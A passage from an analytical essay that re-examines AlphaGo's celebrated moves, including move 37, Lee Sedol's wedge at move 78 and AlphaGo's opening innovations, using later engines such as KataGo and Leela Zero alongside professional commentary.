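G4 fits AI Sensei's description well, because Lee answered it immediately and AlphaGo could then play elsewhere. It may be the exchange that KataGo recommended playing first in the 2019 analysis. That is a guess, since the two analyses probably used different versions of KataGo, but if it is right, AlphaGo played the same two moves that KataGo recommended, in a different order.

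The list also makes P10 look less strange. All four moves press on a White position at the side from the direction of the centre, and two of KataGo's alternatives are ordinary shoulder hits against third-line stones. A strong human player in 2016 would have recognised G4 as a normal move.

Press and Golubev focused more on explaining P10 than on grading it. Their method, BinProp, has a language model write short yes-or-no tests of a position, such as one comparing how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. BinProp keeps the tests that winning positions pass more often than losing ones. They followed P10 and each of the three alternatives through eight-move continuations and found three properties that held after P10 but not after the others.

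Those properties describe how the resulting positions differ, which may not be why KataGo evaluates them as it does. Press and Golubev say they do not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. They also tested BinProp on Go positions where the best move was at least 7.5 points better than the second-best. If Wu is right, move 37 and its alternatives are about equal, so the tests provide little evidence of how well BinProp explains that move.

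KataGo's estimates also depend on the number of visits. To build their Go dataset, Press and Golubev had KataGo propose moves with 512 visits and then evaluate each resulting position with 128. They give no separate settings for move 37. If they used the same ones, a difference of a few tenths of a point between P10 and G4 could easily be search noise.

### One in 10,000 and one in four

AlphaGo's team estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026) traces the estimate to the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017) and DeepMind's match commentary.

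The estimate probably came from AlphaGo's policy network, whose human training data was about 160,000 games played by strong amateurs on an internet server. If so, the estimate applies to strong amateurs, and the odds for a professional such as Lee or Takemiya could have been quite different.

There were 325 empty points on the board after White 36. A random choice among them would land on P10 once in 325 tries, about 30 times as often as the estimate for a human player. The estimate therefore reflects the network's learned prediction that humans would avoid this move. Humans also avoid terrible moves, and a pointless stone on the first line might have had similar odds. Nobody can check the estimate by counting, because that would take tens of thousands of games that reached this exact position. The network extrapolated it from what people did in other positions.

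It is probably out of date as well. *Language Has Two Parameters* notes that someone who plays a fifth-line shoulder hit today can also be quoting the Seoul game. Wu similarly suggests that professionals' intuitions may have changed after years of practice with engines.

KataGo's prior of 25 per cent is 2,500 times as high as 1 in 10,000, but the two numbers measure different things. AlphaGo's team estimated how likely a human was to play the move. KataGo's network learned to predict which moves KataGo's own search would favour, so its prior is closer to a measure of quality. It is still only a first guess, and the search often favours a different move. The other 75 per cent went to other moves, so P10 may not have been the network's first choice.

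The gap also matters in practice. A search visits a move with a 25 per cent prior almost at once, so a reviewer using a recent KataGo network can expect to see P10 among the candidates without placing it on the board.

### Judgment and search

Wu thinks a player would never find move 37 (P10) by brute force alone, because there is no critical tactical problem near it to solve. This contradicts the frequent claim that only a huge search could have discovered the move. He considers the plausible continuations and the shapes they produce obvious. The difficulty is in judging whether those shapes will be good to have on the board over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he doubts that any player or engine could settle that purely by calculation.

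The game record fits this description. After P10, the players made three more simple moves there, P11, O10 and N12, and did not return until move 63. Neither player captured anything there or started a capturing race. The KataGo network gives P10 a quarter of its probability before any search, so KataGo, at least, does not need deep reading to come up with it.

AlphaGo Lee's policy network, by contrast, had learned from human games. If the 1 in 10,000 figure came from that network, it was also roughly the move's prior when AlphaGo's search began. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey (2017) reasoned from the published design that P10 must have had a very high value in the search to overcome such a low prior. The fast rollouts were an unlikely source, since DeepMind had also trained the program that played them on human positions. That left the value network, which had learned from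 self-play.

 

P10's value need not have been much higher than that of the other moves, though. Suppose a search of 100,000 visits uses Wu's version of the search formula, with his constant of 1.1. An ordinary move has a prior of 30 per cent and one-tenth of the visits, while P10 has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the other nine-tenths. The ordinary move's bonus is then 1.1 × 0.3 × 316 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.010 on the scale from −1 to +1, and P10's bonus is practically zero. P10 keeps its share of the visits if its average value is higher by 0.010, which is half a percentage point of win rate. AlphaGo used other constants, but even one five times as large would raise the requirement only to about 2.6 percentage points.

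The low prior thus mainly made it harder for P10 to get its first few visits. After those, a slight advantage in the value network's estimates was enough for AlphaGo to choose the move firmly, even if, as Wu says, other moves were about equally good. The search had to try a move to which the policy network had given a very low probability, and the value network had to rate the quiet positions that followed more highly than the alternatives.

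Bailey found nothing in AlphaGo's published design that guarantees the search will visit every legal move, and so also asked whether AlphaGo might have missed this one. Training involved a good deal of chance, so a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have learned to value such positions. The program that played in Seoul also had some randomness in its search. Bailey concluded that AlphaGo could easily have played something else. The candidate moves were nearly equal, which makes this more likely because small random differences could decide the choice.

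Fan Hui's review of the match data suggests that AlphaGo found the shoulder hit at P10 only after Lee played Q11. A few moves earlier, it had predicted a different continuation and was not considering P10. Once it found the move, it rated P10 even higher than the move it had predicted it would play.

### Was it the best move?

KataGo's analysis does not support the claim that P10 was the best move available. In 2019 its top choice was to play something else first, and Wu says other moves were about as good. One of these moves might be better than the others under perfect play, but no engine can establish that from a position with 325 empty points.

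Some people claim the opposite, that newer engines have shown the move to be suboptimal. A participant in the discussion with Wu, who is not an expert player, said more mildly that P10 was very good but not optimal, while Lee's answer at P11 was KataGo's first choice. AI Sensei's verdict gives the literal claim some support, since KataGo would have played another move first. But "suboptimal" suggests that AlphaGo lost points, and nobody has published a point loss for P10. If KataGo would play P10 two moves later anyway, the loss from playing it early may be tiny.

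A reader with KataGo could test this in an evening by searching the positions after P10, G4, E12 and D12 separately, several times each. If P10 scored lower by clearly more than the spread between repeated searches, KataGo would be rating it as a small mistake. On Wu's account, the moves are more likely to score too close together to rank.

The three published verdicts on move 37 all come from versions of KataGo, so they are not independent. Wu thinks engines are at their best in positions like this one, with many reasonable moves and no sharp tactics, and at their weakest in long forcing sequences. But if KataGo's network misjudges the value of central stones of this kind, no short line of play will expose the error in such a quiet position.

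### Did it turn the game?

Aske Plaat writes in his textbook *Learning to Play* (preface dated 2020) that move 37 changed the course of the game. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, goes further in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), recalling that the stone made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board "that ended up winning the game".

Plaat's statement is obviously true in one sense, because any opening move leads to a different game than another move would have. The KataGo evaluations Wu reports don't support the stronger reading, that P10 put AlphaGo ahead or much further ahead. If it did, the estimate for Black should have jumped when P10 appeared, because the engine had underrated the move, or climbed soon afterwards, because Lee answered badly. Wu reports that the evaluation stayed about level through P10 and the next few moves, and that Lee's reply was sound.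 An Younggil, without a modern engine, had called that reply exquisite in 2016.

A flat evaluation compares P10 only with the engine's other good moves. Human professionals would not have played P10, so AlphaGo may still have gained by finding it if they would have played something worse. But P10 had strong alternatives, and at least one of those on KataGo's list, G4, was well within a professional's reach. If G4 is as good as Wu's remarks suggest, a human playing Black could have kept the balance without considering the fifth line.

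The game record gives some support to Hassabis's argument that AlphaGo needed the stone about a hundred moves later. By moves 112 and 113, the fighting in the centre had reached M10 and M9, two columns away from the Black stones at O10 and P10. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that Lee had been outclassed in some of the middle-game play in the centre, so the stones may well have helped in the part of the game that mattered most. This does not show that P10 was decisive, because a stone at G4 or E12 would have been useful in other ways. Lee's later mistakes also make it harder to attribute the result to move 37.

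The move may have affected Lee in a way that engines don't measure. He spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply, about an eighth of his two hours of main time. By the end of the game he was in the last of his 60-second overtime periods, while AlphaGo was still in its first. The surprise may have deprived him of time and composure that he needed later, but a bad move that looked equally strange could have done the same.

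## Lee Sedol's move 78 and AlphaGo's failed reply

Lee lost the match in Seoul by losing the first three games. He won the fourth, on 13 March 2016, after playing a 78th move that Gu Li called divine. The move has held up less well than move 37. AlphaGo, playing Black, had a sound reply, which a professional commentator examined during the game, but it played elsewhere and lost. Two years later, Leela Zero chose the same wrong reply.

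### The wedge at L11

Lee was White, as in game 2, and the first 11 moves repeated that game. He took territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build up the top and centre, and then invaded. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* puts AlphaGo about ten points ahead before move 78.

In the diagram, X is Black (AlphaGo), O is White (Lee) and the asterisk is move 78, at L11. AlphaGo replied at b (K10). The better reply is a (L10).

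```
   A B C D E F G H J K L M N O P Q R S T
19 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
18 . . . . . . . . . . . . . X . . . . .
17 . . . X O X . X . . . O O X . . . . .
16 . . X . X O . X O . . . X X . X . . .
15 . . . . . . O X . . . . X O . . . . .
14 . . . . . O X . . . . X O O . . . . .
13 . . O . . O X . . O . . X O . . . . .
12 . . . . O X O . . . . X X O . . . . .
11 . . . . O X . . . X * X O X O O O . .
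10 . O O O X . . X . b a . O X X X O . .
 9 . . X X . X . . O . X . O . . . . . .
 8 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 7 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 6 . . X . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 5 . . . . O . . . . . . . . . . O . . .
 4 . O . O X O . . . . . . X . X . O . .
 3 . . . . . O . . X . . . . X O O . . .
 2 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
 1 . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . . .
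```

Black's stones at H10, K11, L9 and M11 close off the centre from below, and White's stone at K13 is on the wrong side of that line. Lee needed to break through it. He played move 78 at L11, a wedge, which is a stone placed between two enemy stones, here K11 and M11. The stone has two liberties, L12 and L10.

The wedge relied on Black's weaknesses on both sides of it. To the right, the four connected Black stones at M11, M12, N12 and N13 now have three liberties, and White can remove another by playing M10. To the left, the Black stones at G13 and G14 have only two liberties, H13 and H14, so a White stone at H14 would threaten to capture them. Lee had prepared this with G12 (move 72) and G15 (move 74), which each took a liberty from that pair. None of these threats was enough alone, but Lee hoped Black could not answer all of them at once.

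### AlphaGo's reply and the collapse

AlphaGo played K10 at move 79. This supported K11 but left the wedge stone with both its liberties, so Lee had time to play M10, which reduced the four Black stones on the right to two liberties. AlphaGo had to defend them with L12. Lee then played K12, which separated K10 and K11 from the rest of Black's stones and left a gap in the line across the centre.

The next few moves were on the right. AlphaGo attacked with N8 and P8. Lee played O9 and P9, which left four more Black stones, the chain from O11 to Q10, with a single liberty at Q9. AlphaGo saved them by playing Q9 at move 87.

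During the game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79 but did not realise until move 87 (NPR, *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer*, 2016). He then explained that by "realise" he meant only the output of the value network, which was around 70 per cent for AlphaGo at move 79 and "dived on move 87". AlphaGo therefore misjudged the position for eight moves.

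AlphaGo eventually played L10 at move 91 and captured the wedge stone, but by then it was too late. Lee answered at J11 and was ahead from then on, according to the commentary on the website Go Game Guru.

The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that AlphaGo made strange moves that lost points when it estimated that it was behind. David Ormerod of Go Game Guru considered moves 87 to 101 typical of programs that use AlphaGo's kind of search. AlphaGo gave no weight to the margin, so once it expected to lose, it did not favor moves that would keep the score close. An Younggil called move 105 the final losing move, and AlphaGo resigned after Lee's move 180.

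### The answer at L10

L10 is an atari, a move that leaves an enemy stone with one liberty. If White continues with M10 as in the game, Black plays L12 and captures the wedge stone immediately. After K10, L12 still left that stone a liberty at L10, which Black didn't have time to fill until move 91.

Kim Myungwan, a 9-dan professional, looked at L10 in his live commentary for the American Go Association and found nothing that worked for White. Within hours of the game, apetresc asked on a Go forum whether the wedge worked against L10 (*Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, 2016). Other players in the thread collected professionals' analysis, including a line from An Younggil that he believed was Black's strongest. The diagram shows the first seven moves of that line, starting with Black's reply to the wedge. Black's moves have odd numbers.

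```
   E F G H J K L M N O
16 X O . X O . . . X X
15 . . O X . . . . X O
14 . O X . . . . X O O
13 . O X . . O . . X O
12 O X O . . 6 . X X O
11 O X 4 . 2 X O X O X
10 X 5 7 X 3 . 1 . O X
 9 . X . . O . X . O .
```

| Move | Point | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | L10 | Leaves the wedge stone with one liberty, L12 |
| 2, White | J11 | Presses K11 from the other side |
| 3, Black | J10 | Stops J11 from linking up with J9 |
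| 4, White | G11 | Threatens to capture F11 and F12 |
| 5, Black | F10 | Connects them to E10 and F9 |
| 6, White | K12 | Leaves K11 with one liberty, K10 |
| 7, Black | G10 | Gives up K11 to guard against a cut at H14 |

Black's last move, G10, is the hard one to find. Black could instead capture the wedge stone at L12, which would also save K11, but An considered G10 critical. A White stone at H14 would separate G13 and G14 from H15. With Black at G10, White's stones at G11 and G12 have only two liberties, so White can't attack G13 and G14 as freely.

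White then captures K11 by playing K10. In An's line, Black answers at K9, followed by White M10, Black L15, White J8 and Black L7. White has saved the wedge stone and captured one of Black's, but Kim also examined this line and agreed that it wasn't good enough for White.

Players in the thread looked for a better continuation for White. One thought White could break out by cutting at H14 first, but then noticed that Black's G10 left White struggling there too. Another passed on a more modest plan from a different website, in which White would use the threat at H14 to reduce Black's territory at the top by about ten points, gain perhaps 15 on the right, and play on in a close but somewhat difficult game. So L10 does not necessarily win the game immediately, but it prevents the wedge from rescuing White's centre, and Lee would still have had to catch up.

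Professional opinion of move 78 changed quickly. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) quotes Redmond calling the move "really brilliant" on the day of the game. Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that by the next day Redmond had gone through the variations and was convinced that the move didn't work. Cho Hyeyeon, another 9-dan, came to the same conclusion.

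The strongest praise came from people who may not have considered L10. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same thread, checked the live broadcasts by Gu Li and Ke Jie and found that neither covered it. An admitted he hadn't seen it while watching. Yet a British 4-dan amateur wrote that his first instinct had been an atari, from above and then from below. L10 is a natural move to consider, but seeing that it works takes a lot of reading.

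### Why AlphaGo missed it

DeepMind first suspected a fault in the program. Hurley (2025), in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, recounts that Silver cancelled the next day's activities so that the team could look for one, but they found nothing. Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told Hurley that Lee's ingenious move had caused the failure.

AlphaGo may have replied badly because it had rated the wedge as very unlikely. A team member told the University of Toronto that the program had given the move a one-in-ten-thousand chance. This type of search can reuse work from earlier turns, so when the opponent plays a move the program rated as likely, it already has a lot of analysis of the replies. After the wedge at L11, AlphaGo would have had almost none. The British amateur suggested that its reading at move 79 was therefore much shallower than usual.

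AlphaGo took its usual minute or so to reply, according to a chart of move times posted in the thread, so it didn't compensate by thinking longer. The player who posted the chart doubted that more time would have helped, and the value network's output supports that view. If lack of preparation had been the whole problem, the network's estimate should have started to fall at move 81 or 83, when AlphaGo had fresh searches of the position.

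Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, offered two other explanations in a talk at Leiden University in June 2016. Another player transcribed his slide in wineandgolover's forum thread about the talk, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The slide listed, with question marks, a horizon effect or a weakness of the value network. A horizon effect occurs when the moves that settle a position lie further ahead than the search reaches, so the program relies on an estimate it makes too early. The value network may have seen too few similar positions in training.

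Huang also said that the latest version answered move 78 correctly. The transcriber's impression was that DeepMind had mostly just trained it more. This suggests that the networks were the source of the problem, but it doesn't rule out the horizon effect, because a better policy network also guides the search to the right lines and lets it go deeper along them. Huang did not choose between the two explanations.

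AlphaGo's records distinguish this failure from its smaller mistakes. In game 5, AlphaGo seemed to have blundered again when it made an exchange that killed its own group in the bottom right. In *Game 5*, the commentary DeepMind published, Fan, Gu and Zhou report that AlphaGo's win rate barely moved and that it was not confused the way it had been in game 4. AlphaGo went on to win the game.

### Leela Zero repeats the reply

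In 2018 an amateur Go player analysed the position with Leela Zero. Its latest network at the time had 10 blocks (groups of layers), half as many as the smaller AlphaGo Zero network. After move 77, Leela Zero estimated Black's winning chance at more than 80 per cent.

The player first had Leela Zero choose White's move and let it run for about 5 million playouts, or visits. The search never visited L11. Under Wu's search settings, a move can go unvisited for that long only if its prior probability is below roughly 1 in 12,000. Leela Zero used other settings, so that number is only a rough guide, but it is close to the probability AlphaGo had given the same move.

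Ignoring L11 wasn't necessarily an error, since a strong engine has little reason to examine a move that doesn't work. But when the player put Lee's wedge on the board, Leela Zero replied at K10, just as AlphaGo had. With White continuing as Lee did, it kept matching AlphaGo's moves until move 83, even with a million playouts.

There the engine played L14 instead of AlphaGo's N8. It ranked L15 first until about 1.7 million playouts, then switched to L14 before the search ended at 2 million. It also rated N8 well.

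Two copies of the same engine played the game out from that point, with 2 million playouts per move. The copy playing White resigned when its winning chance fell below 10 per cent, giving Black the win without a collapse like AlphaGo's.

The player took this as evidence that the wedge was not so godly after all. That conclusion is probably right, but the game is weak evidence for it. An amateur ran it only once, with an early network. Both sides also used the same network, so White could have missed a good continuation for the same reason that Black missed L10. The variations that professionals worked out in 2016 are much better evidence against the wedge, because anyone can play through them and check them for mistakes.

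The experiment raises doubt about how bad AlphaGo's move 79 (K10) was, though one engine game can't settle the question. If Black can still win by playing L14 after K10, M10, L12 and K12, then K10 was inferior but not yet fatal, and the decisive error came later, perhaps at move 83. An's commentary is evidence against this, since it treats AlphaGo's moves from 83 to 85 as appropriate.

The repeated reply matters more for judging engines. Leela Zero had learned without human games or AlphaGo's networks, yet it answered the wedge with the same inferior move, even though human readers had a better answer. A reviewer who used this version to grade move 79 would have found that K10 matched its first choice and seen no mistake. How far such shared errors undermine one engine's endorsement of another is a separate question.

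In the discussion of the test, the British amateur recalled that other programs had refuted the wedge correctly, though he couldn't remember which. He was disappointed that Leela Zero hadn't, because he thought a strong amateur could find L10 with some time.

### KataGo's verdict

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reviewed the game with KataGo in January 2020 and found that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead for Black after move 78. Go Magic, drawing on unnamed modern engines, also says that the move should not work and that Black was still comfortably ahead. Neither source gives a win rate, point loss, visit count or the engine's reply to move 78.

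The engines' estimates agree with the human analysis of L10, in which a reader can follow a short sequence of captures and threats. This is firmer support than move 37 has, because the case for move 37 depends on an engine's evaluation of a quiet position. The estimates don't show how much worse K10 was than L10, or how much worse N8 was than L14 at move 83.

### Is a move good if it beats the opponent?

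Lee never made strong claims about the move. At the press conference, he said he had looked for alternatives and found none, and that the praise puzzled him. AFP reported in November 2019, after he had retired, that he attributed the win to a bug in AlphaGo's response to his "tricky" play. Neowin's *One of the biggest Go players retires* adds that he believed Fine Art, a strong Chinese engine, still had this kind of bug.

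Lee may have been too modest. If Black was already winning before move 78, the wedge did not worsen White's game-theoretic result. A quiet move would probably have lost slowly to a program that rarely gave back a lead. If quiet play left Lee a 5 per cent chance, to use an invented figure, the wedge was the better gamble as long as AlphaGo would go wrong more than one time in 20, even if L10 was a winning reply for Black.

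In the forum thread, Solomon first called the move a bluff, then withdrew the word for the same reason. He considered a trick play to be one that passes up a better move in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. Lee had no better move, and the wedge was the most complicated option available. That makes it a very good move if moves are judged by the chance of beating the actual opponent.

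That move 78 worked once is weak evidence that it was a good gamble, because a poor gamble can also pay off. Leela Zero's reply is better evidence, because it suggests that K10 was the kind of mistake this type of program was prone to make, not a freak result of AlphaGo's search that day. Lee also had some reason to expect an unusual move to cause trouble. According to DW, he told reporters after the game that AlphaGo responded badly when he did something unexpected. It is less clear that he knew this before move 78. At the press conference, he described searching for anything that might work, rather than aiming at a known flaw.

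Move 78 won because AlphaGo answered it incorrectly, and by Huang's account DeepMind trained a version that answered it correctly within three and a half months. The defence above therefore doesn't support the larger claim that Lee found a winning move no machine could find.

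## AlphaGo's other celebrated moves under later analysis

Nobody seems to have published a KataGo point loss for any of AlphaGo's other praised moves. The published evidence consists of an engine-based review of the 2015 and 2016 games, the openings that later engines play, and the win rates in DeepMind's teaching tool. It supports AlphaGo's opening ideas and counts against much of its play in 2015. Several moves that commentators called brilliant have no published evaluation from a stronger engine.

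### The Fan Hui games

AlphaGo made mistakes in its games against Fan Hui in October 2015. Go Magic reports that, according to analysis with modern engines, it missed exchanges, ignored urgent points, and played some solid opening extensions that were inefficient. Fan played better than AlphaGo in parts of some middlegames. His best game was the first, which he lost by 2.5 points, according to a list of AlphaGo's games on the website of CWI, a Dutch research institute. He played less accurately later in the match as he tried harder to force a result.

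Go Magic names no engine and gives no figures, so each error could have lost AlphaGo half a point or ten points. Some of the slack moves may also have been harmless, like move 167 against Lee. *Learning to Play* notes that at move 135 in the second game, AlphaGo passed over another point for a safer move that was enough to win. But safety can't justify the inefficient extensions in the opening, when AlphaGo had no lead to protect.

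### Move 102 of game 1

The diagram shows the right side of the board in AlphaGo's first game against Lee. X marks Black (Lee), O marks White (AlphaGo), and the asterisk marks move 102, at R10.

```
   L M N O P Q R S T
18 O . X X X . . O .
17 . X . O . O O X .
16 . X . X O . X . .
15 O X . X O . . X .
14 O X X . O . . . .
13 X O . . O X . . .
12 X O O . O X . . .
11 X X O . . X . . .
10 . . O . . . * . .
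 9 X O . . . . . . .
 8 O X O . . . X . .
 7 . X O . . . . . .
 6 . X O . . . . . .
 5 . X O . . . O . .
 4 . X O . . . . . .
 3 . X O . . X . . .
 2 X O . . . . . . .
```

Lee had three stones at Q11 to Q13 and another at R8, and could expect a lot of territory behind them. AlphaGo invaded between them. Lee thought for more than ten minutes, and Kim Seongryong, a 9-dan professional, said Lee seemed stunned. A spectator in emeraldemon's forum thread on the game called the move a "spectacular invasion". By move 114, AlphaGo also had stones at S12, S14, R14 and R15, inside the area Lee had hoped to keep.

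Go Magic reports that, in modern engine analysis, AlphaGo (White) was comfortable from very early on and its lead grew steadily after the first fight. On that account, R10 extended or protected an existing lead. Many people watching saw it as the move that turned the game because they thought Lee had been comfortable until then.

That verdict is about the game and doesn't settle whether R10 was the best move on the board or one of several that kept White ahead. David Ormerod of Go Game Guru thought Lee had been catching up since move 81 and lost the game only with his own move 129. If Ormerod was right, the result was still in doubt after the invasion.

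### Moves 151, 157 and 159 of game 2

An Younggil called three of AlphaGo's moves in game 2 brilliant: O14, O12 and M13. All three are within two lines of N12, which Lee had reached when he moved out into the centre after move 37. No one has published a later engine's evaluation of any of them.

These moves would probably be easier to check than move 37. By then the centre was crowded and the stones were in close contact, so an engine's preferred alternative would come with a fairly short sequence that a strong player could read through.

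### The group that died in game 5

AlphaGo's most obvious error in the match, apart from its collapse in game 4, was move 58 of game 5, which it played as White at T7 in the bottom right corner.

```
   L M N O P Q R S T
10 . . . . . . O . .
 9 . . . O O . . . .
 8 . O O X O X X X .
 7 . O X X X O . O *
 6 X X O . . O O X X
 5 . . X X X O X O .
 4 . . . . O a X . .
 3 . . . X . X . . .
 2 . . . . . . . . .
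 1 . . . . . . . . .
```

T7 left the Black stones at S6 and T6 with one liberty. Lee ignored the threat and played Q4, which killed White's group in the corner. Fan reports in *Challenge Match* that many live commentators had just found a strong continuation for White that started with a connection. This was probably also at Q4, since a White stone there would have joined P4 to Q5.

Accounts at the time differed. Rosen wrote in *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* that AlphaGo made a big early mistake and recovered with difficulty. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) mentioned an early move that looked like a mistake but might have been creative and effective. Fan called AlphaGo's choice foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move, though he thought White was not behind at all.

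His main evidence was AlphaGo's win rate, which had been 56 per cent at move 26 and barely changed when the group died. By move 68 it was above 70 per cent. Fan suggested that the dead stones had brought some compensation in the top right. AlphaGo's next move was O17, an attachment against Lee's stone at P17. Earlier in the game Black could have refuted it, but now the refutation would have let White rescue the dead stones.

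The steady win rate rules out one kind of blunder. Redmond suspected that AlphaGo had overlooked the "tombstone squeeze", a long capturing sequence that human players learn as a pattern. If AlphaGo's win rate had depended on the group living, it should have dropped when the group died.

But a steady win rate doesn't make T7 a good move. If AlphaGo's search never found the strong connection, its estimate never included the gain from it, so losing the chance wouldn't have lowered the estimate. Fan thought AlphaGo might have missed a chance to settle the game. The estimate also came from the program that had misjudged game 4 for eight moves two days earlier. At move 90 of the later game, it gave AlphaGo an 84 per cent chance of winning, though according to Go Game Guru's commentary White had only just drawn level.

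T7 looks like a real error, but no one has published a later engine's comparison of it with Q4 that could confirm this or show how large the error was. AlphaGo still won the game. There is also no later verdict on N8, AlphaGo's 40th move in the same game, which Fan praised for loosely linking White's groups across the board.

### White 20 in "Freedom"

DeepMind also published games that AlphaGo had played against itself. In the third, titled "Freedom", each side had one or two minutes per move, compared with five seconds in the first two. On move 20, White attached a stone to a Black stone in the corner. Fan assured readers in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that the move was not a misprint.

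He, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang looked for the idea behind the move. If Black defends the corner, White builds influence towards the left, and Black's territory at the top includes an inefficient stone on the third line. If Black blocks from the outside, White lives in the corner and still has time to attack from the left, so Black's wall is of little use.

Fan supported the first line with tewari analysis, in which a player rearranges the moves that led to a position to see whether any of them look wasteful in the new order. In his rearrangement, two of Black's moves are clearly in the wrong direction. That is good evidence against one natural reply, but it doesn't show that Black has nothing better. In the game, Black chose neither line and extended instead. Fan concluded that he was not sure whether White 20 was good, and no published analysis with a later engine seems to have settled the question.

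Human judgment and AlphaGo's could differ widely, as the rest of the game shows. After move 83 Gu and Zhou called the game totally one-sided in White's favour, while AlphaGo gave White a 51.5 per cent chance of winning. By move 106 its estimate favoured Black, at 56 per cent. White recovered, and Black resigned at move 202. Because the lead changed hands so long after move 20, White's win is hardly evidence that the opening was good.

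Fan was less tentative about White 126, which he called a mistake because it gave up territory without gaining anything in return. AlphaGo put Black's chances of winning at 56 per cent at move 106 and 53 per cent at move 133, so its estimate of White's chances rose over the stretch that included White 126. Zhou thought Black had also played badly in that stretch, which may have masked the move's effect.

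### The early 3-3 invasion

AlphaGo's opening ideas are easier to study afterward than its single moves because they can recur in thousands of games. The best known is the early 3-3 invasion. The 3-3 point is where the third lines cross in a corner. If the opponent has a stone on the neighboring 4-4 point, a player can play at 3-3 and take the corner immediately. Go teachers used to advise against this in the opening because it gives the opponent a strong wall facing the rest of the board.

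In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) give an example in which Black invades at C3. The textbook sequence then includes two exchanges on the lower side. Black plays D2 and C2 to secure the corner, while White strengthens the wall with E2 and F3. AlphaGo left out these exchanges, which made the corner a little less safe, but Black could still escape along the left side or finish the sequence later, and White's influence was only moderate.

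Later engines also play the early 3-3 invasion. In *KataGo 7 komi self-play*, a commentary on a game between two copies of KataGo, the professional Törmänen was surprised that Black passed up an early chance to invade a corner at 3-3, because modern engines often invade there early. Black's choice shows that the invasion is optional. DeepMind's teaching tool also suggests this. In one position after six moves, it rated a 3-3 invasion only 0.1 percentage points above the corner enclosure that a human professional had played, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

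Engine analysis confirms that the early invasion is playable, contrary to traditional theory. It does not show that the invasion is better than the older moves, and no published figure measures how much AlphaGo gained by leaving out the exchanges.

A contributor to *O Meien on AlphaGo* offered a reason why such moves work. In his reading, Japanese professionals thought the programs were trying to make their opponents overconcentrated, with too many stones protecting the same area. An early invasion gives the opponent a wall, which is inefficient if the opponent already had stones nearby. He applied the same reasoning to shoulder hits.

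Human players have taken up the new openings. In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver says that sequences AlphaGo Zero discovered are now the norm in top-level play. In vier's forum thread *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, John Fairbairn named direct 3-3 invasions, early shoulder hits and contact plays as AI's lasting contribution to the game. This popularity adds little evidence beyond the engines' evaluations, since today's professionals study with those same engines.

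### The Magic Sword and the second-line crawl

The Magic Sword is a family of complicated corner sequences named after the cursed blades of the Japanese swordsmith Muramasa. Usually one player takes the corner and the other takes the side. AlphaGo, as White, often preferred to let Black shut it in, taking territory in return. Most players would have rejected this because it gives Black a powerful wall. White then approaches the wall, which may become a target if Black does not reinforce it.

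Baker and Fan wrote that the line proves sound on deeper inspection, but that judgment came from AlphaGo and the people who worked with it. They also reported that Kim Jiseok, one of South Korea's leading professionals, played it in a tournament and won, though one win is weak evidence about a corner sequence. No later engine's evaluation of the line has been published, so its present standing is unclear.

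The same goes for a stranger example in their article, in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, from S8 to S13. According to a Go proverb, the second line leads only to defeat, and AlphaGo got just four points of territory there while White gained strength and influence. AlphaGo evaluated the exchange as worthwhile because the stones kept White's groups apart, and it later reduced White's influence from above and below. Nobody has reported whether KataGo would make the same exchange.

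### What the teaching tool says about Master's moves

The only detailed numbers come from AlphaGo itself. In *lets review master*, dhu163 and Uberdude's forum discussion of Master's 60 online games, Uberdude, a British 4-dan amateur, compared the moves with DeepMind's teaching tool. His first example was Master's second game, which it played as White against the 2-dan professional Zhang Zilang. The losses below are in percentage points of win rate for the player who made the move.

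| Move | Player | Played | Higher-rated move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Master | E3 | E4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | Master | D14, a shoulder hit | Shoulder hit on the other side of the board | 0.5 |
| 12 | Master | F14 | Q13, a shoulder hit | 0.4 |
| 13 | Zhang | L3 | D9 | 2.3 |
| 14 | Master | N3 | Q13, a shoulder hit | 1.0 |
| 19 | Zhang | P14 | D10 | 3.4 |

Zhang's losses were several times as large as Master's. Black's win rate fell from about 47 per cent at the start to 27 per cent by move 29, although Redmond, who reviewed the game, considered most of Zhang's moves up to that point normal.

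The tool's figures support Master's use of shoulder hits. Where they differ from Master's choice at moves 10, 12 and 14, the higher-rated move is another shoulder hit, or the same one played sooner. The figures also suggest that Zhang should have ignored the first shoulder hit and played at D9, on the left side. KataGo considers such moves too, and Press and Golubev list some among the alternatives to move 37.

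Uberdude put the error in the tool's figures at about half a percentage point, so Master's own small losses need to be interpreted with care. Black's win rate was 47.1 per cent after Zhang's first move and 46.6 after Master's reply. Master can't have gained half a point by answering, because the first figure already assumed White's best reply. Master's losses at moves 10 and 12 are no larger than that discrepancy.

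Uberdude suggested another explanation for move 10, which is that DeepMind had made Master choose its opening moves partly at random. Programs of this type can do so with a setting called temperature. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, the probability of playing a move $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

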